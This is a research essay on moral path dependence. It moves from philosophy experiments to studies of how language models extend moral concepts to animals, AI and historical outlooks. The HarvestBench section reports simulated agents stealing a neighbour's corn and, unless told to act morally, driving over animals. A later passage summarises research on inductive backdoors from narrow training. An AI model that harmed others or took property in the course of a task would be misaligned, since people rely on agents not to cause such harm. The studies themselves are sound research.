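The result also depends on the weights. If faithfulness had counted for more, she might have kept all five judgments and accepted a messier theory. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight a reasoner gives to faithfulness, though they don't claim to know the right weights.

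### Thousands of starting points

In 2023 the philosopher Andreas Freivogel used this model to test whether reasoners converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences and their negations, and gave each set two reasoners with different random commitments. He looked at the runs that reached a full equilibrium, meaning that the position had the highest possible score and its theory implied all of the reasoner's commitments and nothing else. Of the 13,621 starting positions that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77 per cent led to only one. The rest could lead to more than one, depending on how the program broke ties.

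Two reasoners agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each reasoner had exactly one possible end point, and the two shared the same end point in only 648 of those pairs (27 per cent).

Reflection still brought reasoners closer. Freivogel called two positions compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among the pairs he compared, the share that were compatible rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Part of this increase came from reasoners removing contradictions from their own views, since a position that contradicts itself isn't compatible with anything. Reasoners who started with similar views also tended to finish with similar ones.

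Freivogel also tried every possible starting position for 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting positions reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different end points. Yet in all 30 sets, for every sentence, one end point included the sentence and another included its negation. If the sentences had been about which beings have moral standing, then for each being, one careful reasoner would have granted it standing and another would have denied it.

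These reasoners differed more than real people do, because Freivogel let them start anywhere, while almost everyone today starts by believing that adult humans have standing. But real moral views involve far more than seven sentences, and Freivogel expects that larger problems would produce more end points. He thinks the reasoners came closer together mainly because they all preferred systematic theories. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because a shared preference for simple theories leads towards the truth only if the moral truth is simple.

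*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) presents a second model, in which reasoners meet cases one at a time. The model represents a case as a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle as a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. For some cases, the reasoner has an intuition to accept or reject the case. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the reasoner can ignore the intuition, move the central case, change the limit or postpone the case.

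Groups of ten reasoners who started with different principles usually reached close to ten different equilibria. Even reasoners who started with the same principle and shared the same intuitions could reach different equilibria, because they resolved conflicts differently and each choice limited the later ones. They diverged more when they met the cases in different orders. Surprisingly, they also diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each intuition could create another conflict.

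Order probably matters less in real life than in the model, because the model's reasoners never reopen a case they have decided, like the judges who treated their decisions about 4 and 6 as fixed. The reasoners also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect they would converge much faster if they did.

### Trolley problems in a different order

Real people can change their minds and have usually heard other people's arguments. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether the order in which people see moral dilemmas still affects their judgments. The study gave pairs of dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one dilemma, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone pushes a man in front of it. In the other, someone can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the boxcar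 down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person.

People usually judge pushing the man more harshly than flipping the switch, but they also want to be consistent. Of the philosophers who read about the push first, 73 per cent rated the two acts the same, compared with 54 per cent of those who read about the switch first. Later in the questionnaire, the philosophers judged the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect of saving others. In the first group 46 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 per cent in the second. Many of them seem to have chosen a principle that fitted the judgments they had just made. Reflective equilibrium recommends fitting principles to judgments in this way, so someone who follows the method can end up accepting a principle because of the order in which they read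 the cases.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment, which tested whether expertise or reflection would reduce the effect of order. Participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Flipping the switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Of the people who saw the push case first, 45 per cent gave both cases the same rating, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw the switch case first.

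The order of the cases affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave both acts the same rating when the switch came first and 56 per cent did when it came second. Other philosophers shifted less, from 42 to 52 per cent, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Half of all participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order affected them just as much.

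Wording also affected philosophers' choices. In scenarios where an unusual disease or a nuclear accident threatened hundreds of people, 79 per cent of philosophers preferred a gamble when the outcomes were worded as deaths, but only 32 per cent did when the same outcomes were worded as lives saved.

The effect of order on principles is less certain. In the 2015 experiment, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the switch case came first and 62 per cent when it came second, so the earlier result was not replicated. But only 66 philosophers took the test under conditions close to the original, too few to overturn the earlier result.

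Some critics doubt that these results reveal a bias. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that people may learn something from the first case that rightly changes how they see the second. This is plausible for a student meeting the dilemmas for the first time, but less so for an ethicist who has taught them for years. Regina Rini argued that philosophers with settled views should remember their answers, so the shifts might come from philosophers without settled views. In the 2015 experiment, however, philosophers who said their opinions had been stable shifted at least as much as the rest. They may have been wrong about how stable their opinions were, but then they couldn't have relied on their confidence to judge whether order was influencing them.

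Order effects don't seem to require strong emotion either. In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) found them in dilemmas about sacrificing an object.

### Choosing how to reflect

One might reply that a minute with a questionnaire isn't careful reflection, and that we should consider instead what people would conclude under ideal conditions. On a popular view in metaethics, you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, one who had all the relevant information and had thought everything through. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may not lead to the same values.

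For example, one version of you might spend a thousand years alone with a library, another might spend them arguing with people who disagree, and a third might learn what it is like to be a pig. Unless they all reached the same conclusion, you would have to choose which one to trust. An idealised version of yourself couldn't make that choice for you, because you would first have to decide which version to ask. Carlsmith concludes that you may treat one of these versions as an authority if you wish, but that you make this choice with your current values. Beisbart and colleagues' model raises the same problem on a small scale, since a reasoner can't use the score to choose the weights that define it.

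Reflection can still be useful if Carlsmith's argument is right. If you want to avoid hurting animals and wrongly believe that fish feel nothing, almost any sensible way of reflecting would correct your mistake. The difficulty arises when different versions of you know the same facts and still disagree.

Moral realists can answer that people who still disagree haven't had enough information or time. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics is a very young subject, and that nobody can yet predict whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. Chemists in 1700 disagreed about why things burn, but their disagreement was no reason to think the question had no answer. The order effects needn't worry realists much either, because people's judgments of length and colour also depend on what they have just seen, and we don't conclude from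 this that objects have no length.

But we can't check a judgment of moral standing the way we can check a judgment of length with a ruler. Saying that people need more time to converge could also explain away any disagreement, however long it lasts. Philosophers have already had time to agree on more than they do. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63 per cent of philosophers favoured flipping the switch in the trolley problem and only 13 per cent opposed it, yet philosophers' support was spread fairly evenly across three rival kinds of moral theory. They largely agree about this familiar case without agreeing on the principle they would need to judge an unfamiliar one.

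Neither computer model can refute the realist, because the simulated reasoners have no moral facts to discover. In Freivogel's model, sentences are letters joined by random arguments, and no fact makes one end point correct. The models can test whether coherence alone would make people's views converge, and it mostly doesn't. Many rival views can be made equally consistent, so if Singer is right that reasoning leads people everywhere towards impartiality, it must be because some principles have better reasons behind them.

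### From individuals to societies

These experiments could overstate or understate how much order matters to a society. Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured judgments made minutes apart, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts a week. A country can argue about a question for decades, and its citizens hear many sides. If they had met the arguments in different orders, the order effects might largely cancel out.

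Often, though, everyone in a country considers cases in the same order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could detect the effect of order because they showed half of their participants one order and half the other, but Alabama's judges all considered fetuses killed in the womb before they considered frozen embryos. If the first case influences most people in the same direction, there is no group that started with a different case to balance them. Courts and legislatures may then preserve the result long after the people who reached it have forgotten their reasons.

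Discussion could reduce these differences without necessarily leading people to the best view. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that adding a few influential reasoners to their model would reduce the number of equilibria, even if those reasoners had no special insight, much as countries can come to agree by copying a powerful neighbour.

Order also matters less for some judgments than for others. The average rating for pushing the man was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, a difference less than a third as large as the one for the switch. People had a firmer view of the push, and their ratings of the switch moved towards it. We should therefore expect the order in which people happen to consider cases to affect their judgments about disputed ones, such as embryos and perhaps crabs, much more than the judgment that slavery is wrong, which people reached repeatedly in societies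 that had little else in common.

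## How language models extend moral concepts in experiments

Large language models start from human beliefs, unlike the simulated reasoners in Freivogel's study, which started from random ones. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing, and its developers then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. It learns words such as "harm" and "person" from the ways people have used them. Researchers can test how it applies those words, change one part of its training and test it again, which they can't do with a society.

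The results are easy to misread. A model that calls a practice wrong may still take part in it when given a job to do, much as people do. If a model gives a humane answer about lobsters, it may only be repeating what people have written about them, so the answer is weak evidence of how the model would treat a being that nobody has written about.

### Answers that follow custom

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models from six developers on 1,003 short statements, such as a remark about how durable a pair of buffalo-hide boots is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, wrote the statements, and three people checked them. Each model judged whether a statement was speciesist and, in a separate task, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but only 34 per cent morally wrong.

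These answers can be consistent, because someone can agree that wearing leather puts human interests ahead of a cow's and still see nothing wrong with it. The 86 per cent is also weak evidence that models can recognise speciesism. Every statement in the test counted as speciesist, so a model that applied the label to everything would have scored 100 per cent.

The models' moral judgments varied with what people use the animal for. They judged 49 per cent of the statements about fur to be wrong, but only 38 per cent of those about hunting, 30 per cent of those about leather and 28 per cent of those about meat. This order roughly matches Western custom, which restricts fur more than leather and treats meat as normal. The rates also varied by animal, from 69 per cent for rabbits to 27 per cent for sheep, but the statements about rabbits and sheep may have described different uses.

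Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with the sentence 59 per cent of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95 per cent of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. Nobody has shown that pigs feel less than dogs, so the models seem to have learned this distinction from people.

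Newer models did not do consistently better. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the statements to be wrong. All the models in the study are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are probably out of date. A more basic limit is that people have written so much about eating meat and wearing fur that a model can answer questions about them by imitation, without extending a concept to anything new.

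### Species or intelligence

Jotautaitė and colleagues came closer to testing extension when they gave seven models moral dilemmas that psychologists had already given to people. In one set, two boats are sinking and you can save the passengers of only one. The models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. They preferred humans more strongly than American adults had, and much more strongly than children aged five to nine had. Yet on a questionnaire that measures speciesist attitudes on a scale up to 7, the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while people averaged about 3.6.

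Two rules could explain the boat results. A model might put humans first because they are human, or because it assumes they have greater mental abilities than dogs. These rules give different answers in another set of dilemmas, in which a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease and there is medicine for only one of them. Each dilemma states how mentally capable the human and the chimpanzee are.

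When the human and the chimpanzee had equal abilities, all seven models chose the midpoint of the scale, favouring neither. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee. Human participants in the published study had favoured the human every time. The study may have been in the models' training data, but the models did not reproduce its participants' answers. Their answers may instead reflect the work of philosophers such as Singer, who have argued for decades that species alone should not count.

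When choosing between two humans, nearly all the models clearly favoured the one with greater cognitive capacity, while people showed only a weak preference. A model that consistently applied a preference for cognitive capacity would rank a newborn far below an adult, which is the problem Bentham saw in tests based on reason. But the dilemmas did not include a newborn, and a model may have learned to treat babies as an exception.

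Jotautaitė and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. Their dilemmas drew attention to cognitive capacity, and a model may give weight to whatever a question emphasises. Researchers could check this by describing the two patients as differing in something irrelevant, such as hair colour, and seeing whether the models still choose between them.

### A lesson about AI that affected answers about animals

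Developers train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious, because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions and lead others to trust a chatbot too much. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) examined whether safety training also affects mind attribution (ascribing thoughts, feelings or consciousness to an entity). They compared three small models, one from Meta and two from Google, with versions of the same models in which they had largely reversed the effects of safety training. They also asked 500 people the same questions about other entities.

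| Average mind attribution (0 to 10) | People | Models as released | Safety training reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |
| The model itself | not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 |

The released models agreed closely with people about everything except animals, whose minds they rated more than two points lower. The developers wanted a particular answer about one new case, the model itself, and seem to have shifted the models' answers about animals too, presumably without intending to.

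This resembles the example in which the judges excluded the case at 6 and then had to exclude 4 as well, with the AI in the place of 6 and animals in the place of 4. Developers trained the model not to claim a mind, and that decision affects what the model later says about a dog or a crab. Because of this path dependence, the model might have ended up with a different view of animals if developers had first trained it to take animal minds seriously and only then trained it not to claim a mind.

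That last step is a guess, because Kim and colleagues did not vary the order of training. Under Page's strict definition, showing path dependence would require teaching two copies of a model the same lessons in opposite orders and comparing the results. Kim and colleagues showed only that training aimed at one kind of case can change a model's answers about another.

This explanation is partly an inference, because Kim and colleagues did not train any model to deny having a mind. They reversed safety training as a whole, which also covers things like refusing to help with crimes. To test the cause more directly, they strengthened whatever in the models corresponds to claiming to be conscious. This raised the ratings about twice as much as reversing safety training did, which supports their explanation. But it took the rating for animals to 7.54, well above the human average, and the rating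 for technology to 6.82, compared with 1.86 from people. So the change led the models to attribute minds to almost everything, rather than simply restoring an ordinary view of animals.

The ratings could also have risen because the models became more likely to agree with any suggestion. Ratings for human minds hardly changed, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they started at about 7 and had less room to rise. The models also became more likely to endorse belief in God and the supernatural, while their scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs stayed the same.

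A model that attributes less of a mind to animals could be less concerned about harming them, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. Larger models may not have the same problem. Early in the project, suppressing claims of consciousness also made models worse at reasoning about what other people believe, but that side effect disappeared in newer versions.

### Teaching a model to care about animals

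Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to increase a model's concern for animals. They chose animals partly because developers had given the subject little attention, so the effects of new training would be easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on about 2,500 invented documents, including policy memos, research abstracts and news reports. The documents described competent institutions that took animal welfare into account and got better results, but did not tell readers to care about animals. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers.

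Both copies then answered 26 test questions, many of them practical, such as how to move a colony of foxes out of a city park. Another language model marked the answers on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on documents scored 77 per cent, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40 per cent.

This comparison favours the documents because they were much longer. The first copy was trained on about 5.1 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, roughly 27 times as much as the second copy, which was trained on about 0.19 million. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of text.

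The advantage also faded when Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both copies on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48 and 42 per cent. After 5,000 they were about 52 per cent each, with no significant difference. The first copy had lost much of its gain, while the second had improved by more than ten points. Because the second copy improved without learning anything new about animals, the test seems to measure skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals.

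The advantage of documents over questions and answers clearly disappeared, but the effect of the training may not have worn off entirely. In a separate comparison, one copy of the model learned from documents about animal welfare and another from similar documents about urban density, and both then went through 5,000 unrelated examples. The copy trained on animal welfare still scored 56 per cent, against 45 per cent for the other.

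Brazilek and Tidmarsh also claim that compassion transferred from animals to humans, even though they say the documents never mentioned humans. The copy trained on animal welfare scored significantly higher than the urban density copy on a test of compassion towards humans, both before and after further training. If compassion did transfer, this would be similar to the spillover that Anthis and Paez looked for in human societies, but with evidence from a controlled experiment.

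But the evidence is thin. Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote the test themselves. They say it has 15 questions, but the categories they list add up to 20. Only five of those are about compassion for humans, and others cover topics such as AI systems seeking power. Both copies often gave incoherent answers because they had so little training in conversation.

Many of the documents also stated that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy, and one of the published samples praises "welfare-conscious" AI without mentioning animals. In another experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI assistants raised scores more than documents that only praised animal welfare. The model may therefore have learned to play a kind assistant, who would be kind to people too. That would be a useful result, but the model would not have extended a concept from pigs to humans.

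The claim about unfamiliar beings is the most relevant here but has the least support. The test includes questions about creatures that don't exist. In one, a marine biologist has discovered the Klyr, small crustacean-like animals that live on deep-sea vents and signal to each other with light, and asks whether to take dozens of them to a laboratory. The answer from the copy trained on documents put the Klyr's well-being and habitat first. The comparison model's answer also recommended considering the effects of removing them, but put less emphasis on the animals themselves. Brazilek and Tidmarsh give no separate score for such questions, but they report that the copy trained on animal welfare did better than the urban density copy in almost every category.

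Extending a concept well also means leaving out what it doesn't cover. Some questions test this with things that resemble sentient beings but plainly aren't sentient. On these, the copy trained on animal welfare did slightly worse than the urban density copy, although both animal-trained copies had scored perfectly in the earlier comparison. The Klyr are enough like crabs that a model could treat them well by analogy, which would be harder with a machine or a frozen embryo.

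### What agents do

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) puts nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated farm game. When an animal blocks the way, the tractor stops, and the model can drive over the animal without using extra fuel, swerve around it, usually for two units of fuel, or avoid the whole pasture for more. The tractors carry enough fuel to finish the harvest without hitting anything.

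The instructions state that the model will be scored on crops and teamwork. One version adds a score for whether the model behaves as a moral agent, without defining the term. Neither version mentions how to treat animals.

| Model | Animals driven over when told to act morally | When morality was not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
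| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no comparable figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which damage the tractor, so they could use the controls. Most models' concept of moral conduct evidently includes animals, but they applied it only when asked to act morally. When asked, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a pig was a living creature worth two units of fuel, but without that request it reasoned that the pig was "just an obstacle". Haiku also needed to reason before choosing. With its reasoning turned off, it hit 94 per cent of the animals even when told to act morally.

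The models could also steal corn from a neighbour's field. All of them did, and the instruction to act morally made little difference to how often. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game stopped to prompt the models about each animal but never prompted them about the theft.

Small changes to the instructions also affected how the models treated animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed a few lines about how the tractor works, which didn't mention animals, the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over fell from 39 per cent to about 4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 18 to 3. Adding other text of the same length did not restore the higher rates. With the lines about the tractor, Gemini tended to reason like a driver following the rules of the machine, and without them it reasoned more about morality. Like Edwin with the aeroplane, the model treated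 the same pig differently depending on how it approached the case.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, all nine would lean in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. Every model also spared pigs more often than boars. Wild boar are the ancestors of domestic pigs, so this is unlikely to reflect a view about which of them suffers more. The models may have been protecting the farmer's property or treating wild animals as pests. The amount of fuel needed to swerve also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of the animals when swerving used one unit of fuel and 39 per cent when it used eight.

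No real animal was at risk, and the models sometimes remarked that they were playing a game, but these remarks did not predict whether they spared the animals. Brazilek and colleagues ran the main tests in July 2026, and flagship models released since then may behave differently. The researchers had to exclude Claude Opus 5 because it gave no answer in about a quarter of the encounters, apparently due to a content filter.

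Another experiment tested whether agents consider animals without being asked. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book activities for tourists in 13 situations. In one, a customer in Seville wants an authentic local spectacle, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent that chose at random would avoid harming animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 per cent of the time, and the two worst only 19 per cent.

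The comparison with chance makes the models look worse than they were, because Brazilek and colleagues designed the harmful option to fit the customer's request best. They didn't test what human travel agents would book. When the instructions described a company that favours what is good for people, animals and places, the models avoided the harmful option 48 percentage points more often on average.

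The differences between situations are better evidence about imitation. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45 per cent of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2 per cent. Brazilek and colleagues used web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate what share of the public discussion of each activity concerned animal welfare. The models avoided an activity more often when that share was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The total amount of discussion about welfare predicted their choices less well.

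The models' choices seem to have depended more on how prominent the complaints about an activity were than on what happens to the animal. If the models had been applying a general concept of harm, what happens to the animal should have mattered most. But 13 situations is a small sample, and people may complain most about the activities that really are the most cruel, in which case both explanations would predict the same pattern.

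The models also rank differently in the two experiments. Of the four models tested in both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at avoiding harmful bookings and worst at avoiding animals on the farm. A model can identify a harm that nobody has mentioned and still not make a sacrifice to prevent one in front of it, so a single score for how a model treats animals could be misleading.

### Models that have read only old books

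All these models were trained on modern arguments about animals, so their answers can't show whether a learner would have reached the same conclusions without those arguments. Some researchers now train models only on text from before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and mentions a family of models called Ranke-4B whose training texts end at various dates between 1913 and 1946.

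It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of a model trained on old text. Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1930, could still name who was American president in 1936, according to Luo and colleagues. Teaching such a model to hold a conversation may also introduce modern attitudes if a modern model writes the example answers. Luo and colleagues therefore built their example answers from passages in old sources, using only words from the passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

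An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, adapted existing models to texts from each century since the thirteenth, in order to study how AI systems might keep up with changing values. Because those models had already learned from modern text, they are less suitable for testing what someone who had never read any would conclude.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closer to a moral test. They asked Talkie to complete 12 sentences based on opinion polls. In one, for example, it had to judge a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. But they were mainly studying living people, and had 240 participants talk with either Talkie or a modern model and guess how it would complete some of the sentences. After talking with Talkie, participants lowered their average rating of how much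 people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty from 5.5 to 4.7 out of 7. Among those who talked with the modern model, the average fell by only about 0.15.

Yakura and colleagues chose questions that people before 1930 could have understood, so their study doesn't show how Talkie would judge a case that nobody had yet imagined. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model trained only on older text would extend its moral concepts as later generations did. Researchers could ask a model trained only on text up to 1913 about battery cages or frozen embryos. Testing several models with different cut-off dates would help show whether their answers converge.

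The results would still need careful interpretation, since a model trained on text from before 1780 might condemn slavery only by repeating Benezet's pamphlets, not by reasoning. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, also cites work by Benjamin Breen showing that training on nineteenth-century text does not necessarily give a model a coherent nineteenth-century point of view. Modern models are very good at imitating the period. When asked for a text from 1884, GPT-6 usually produces one that an automated judge dates to within four years of that. But GPT-6 was also trained on later text, so its answers can't show what people in 1884 would have gone on to conclude.

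Models can also take on the outlook of another period by accident. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to use outdated names for bird species. The model then began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. The training examples fitted at least two rules, to use old names for birds or to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and the model often followed the second.

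The same could happen with moral training. A developer who teaches a model an old-fashioned view about one kind of case might also give it the broader moral outlook of the people who held that view, including their opinions about who counts morally. Testing the model only on that kind of case would not reveal this, just as asking Betley's model only about birds would not have revealed that it had begun answering as if it were in another century.

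## How far human history is a guide to AI, and what developers could do

Some of what happened in human history would happen to any learner. In the example of the sixteen kinds of being, 64 rules fitted all the agreed cases, and a machine that had only those cases to learn from could choose among the rules no better than a court could. So we should expect AI systems to meet cases that their training examples don't settle. We can't be as confident that they will show path dependence. It arose with the cases at 4 and 6 because the judges treated each decision as fixed when they made the next one. Whether it arises in AI depends on how developers train and replace models.

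### What a model inherits

A language model learns its moral concepts from human writing, so those concepts can reflect historical accidents even if the order of the model's own training makes no difference. The models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested judged fur more harshly than leather, in line with Western custom. If campaigners had turned against leather first, today's models might well judge leather more harshly.

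Developers also train their models on much of the same text, so when models from different companies agree about a being whose moral standing is disputed, that is weak evidence that they reached the same view independently. Thirty colonies under one imperial government are likewise weak evidence about slavery, because their policies were not independent.

### How societies and models change

Societies often keep an unjust practice because some of their members profit from it. An AI model doesn't profit from slavery or eat factory-farmed meat, so it has less reason of its own to prefer a convenient answer about who has moral standing. This alone would make path dependence less likely, because vested interests help keep early decisions in place. But the model learned from people who had such interests, and companies with their own interests decide how to train it. A company that sells an AI's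 work, for example, would have a financial reason to doubt that the AI can be wronged.

Societies also change because people die and their children see things differently. Developers replace models much faster. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after introducing it, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If every new model started afresh, this turnover would make path dependence less likely. But Anthropic uses its model Claude to write training material for later versions, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. If one version treats crabs as objects, its answers could teach the next version to do the same, much as a court ruling becomes a precedent.

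Anthropic guards against this by requiring all of Claude's training to be consistent with a written constitution. This is like making the judges compare every newcomer with the original cases at 0 and 10, which removed the effect of order in that example. It works only if the constitution is clear about the case, and it is least likely to be clear about a disputed being.

Enslaved people could argue, escape and revolt, which kept providing evidence against the claims made about them. Crabs and fetuses can't correct an AI that misjudges them, so an early mistake about them is more likely to last. AI systems can talk, but developers influence what they say about themselves. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs them not to make confident claims about whether they are conscious, and gives "No, I am not conscious" as an example of a bad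 answer. That is a reasonable policy when nobody knows the truth, but a model that follows it gives us no evidence about its own experience, so an early mistake about AI is also harder to correct.

People encountered the arguments about slavery over many centuries, but a model trained on shuffled texts gets Gregory of Nyssa's sermon, the *Dred Scott* ruling and the news of abolition more or less together. This part of its training is closer to what Page calls "phat" dependence, in which the set of past events matters but their order doesn't, so strict path dependence is less likely. Order may matter more in the later stages of training, which developers carry out one after another. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that much of what a model gained from documents about animal welfare faded when they trained it on something else.

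Because the model's training data also includes how each dispute ended, the model can learn the wrong lesson from the outcome. The history of slavery fits the rule that nobody may own a being who can suffer and reason, but it also fits the rule that whoever argues for including a new group is right. A model that learned the second rule would condemn slavery as firmly as anyone, but it would also agree with the railroad's lawyers who argued in 1886 that corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment.

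The clearest reason to expect less path dependence in AI than in human history is that developers can retrain a model. They can also train two copies in different orders and compare the results. But they will correct a mistake only if they notice it and regard it as one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. Even if developers notice that a model ignores the interests of pigs, they may not think it needs correcting if they find factory farming acceptable.

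Finally, five histories are a small sample. If extending a moral category were path-dependent in 55 per cent of cases, five independent cases would all be path-dependent about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). So even if all five histories had clearly shown path dependence, which they didn't, the true rate could easily be little more than half. The five also influenced one another. Lawyers for an elephant cited the freeing of slaves, and corporations won rights under an amendment written for former slaves. If the five histories contain only as much information as two independent cases, a true rate of 22 per cent would be just as compatible with all five showing path dependence. The small sample should make us less sure of any estimate of path dependence in AI, but it doesn't make path dependence more or less likely.

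### Attitudes to machines that might feel

AI systems may be the next beings whose moral standing people dispute. In a 2025 article, Lucius Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch used attitudes to animals to consider how people might come to think about AI consciousness. They argue that psychological, social and economic factors influence these attitudes, so we shouldn't expect public opinion simply to follow the science.

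Familiarity and cost have affected which animals people protect. With AI, such factors could make people more or less inclined to protect it. Unlike a pig, a chatbot can talk about its feelings in fluent English, so people may attribute a mind to it too readily. A company selling artificial companions might encourage that impression, while one selling office software might prefer customers to see its product as a tool.

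Experts and the public may already hold very different views about digital minds. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola discusses a survey of experts he conducted with Brad Saad. The experts put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and that they will actually exist at 73 per cent. Caviola found these figures surprisingly high, and thinks most people would be more surprised than he was. However, experts who agree to answer questions about digital minds may be unusually open to the idea.

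The animal case also suggests that it matters whether people consider a being's standing before or after they come to depend on using it. Leenaert, who writes about animal advocacy, argues that people who met a new kind of being could think about it more clearly while they weren't yet eating it. Protecting it by law would also be easier, since hardly anyone would lose by it. The octopus farming bans that Washington and California passed in 2024 provide some support for this, as neither state yet had an industry to object. By contrast, the judges who ruled against Happy the elephant worried about how a ruling in her favour would affect everyone who already kept animals.

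If Leenaert is right, path dependence is more likely with AI, because businesses are coming to rely on it before anyone knows whether it can feel. But acting early doesn't necessarily mean granting AI standing. Idaho denied it legal personhood in 2022, when few people depended on it.

### Extrapolating what people would want

Developers could try to avoid these accidents by building an AI that acts on what people would want after ideal reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed this in 2004 and called it "coherent extrapolated volition". It means, roughly, what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

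The AI would first work out how each person's wishes would change under those conditions. It would then act on the wishes that the idealised people strongly share. Where they would disagree, it would mostly hold back. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorise one.

The best argument for this proposal is that it wouldn't preserve the errors of whoever built the AI. If the Athenians of Aristotle's time had built an AI with their existing values, it would have protected slavery. But Aristotle's defence of slavery relied partly on a false claim about how well some people can reason, and an AI guided by what the Athenians would have wanted if they had known more would have had to reject that claim.

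The main objection is that idealised people may not agree. Freivogel's simulated reasoners mostly disagreed, and Carlsmith argued that even one person could be idealised in several ways. The proposal gives the least guidance about the beings people disagree about most. Holding back also isn't neutral if it lets an existing practice continue.

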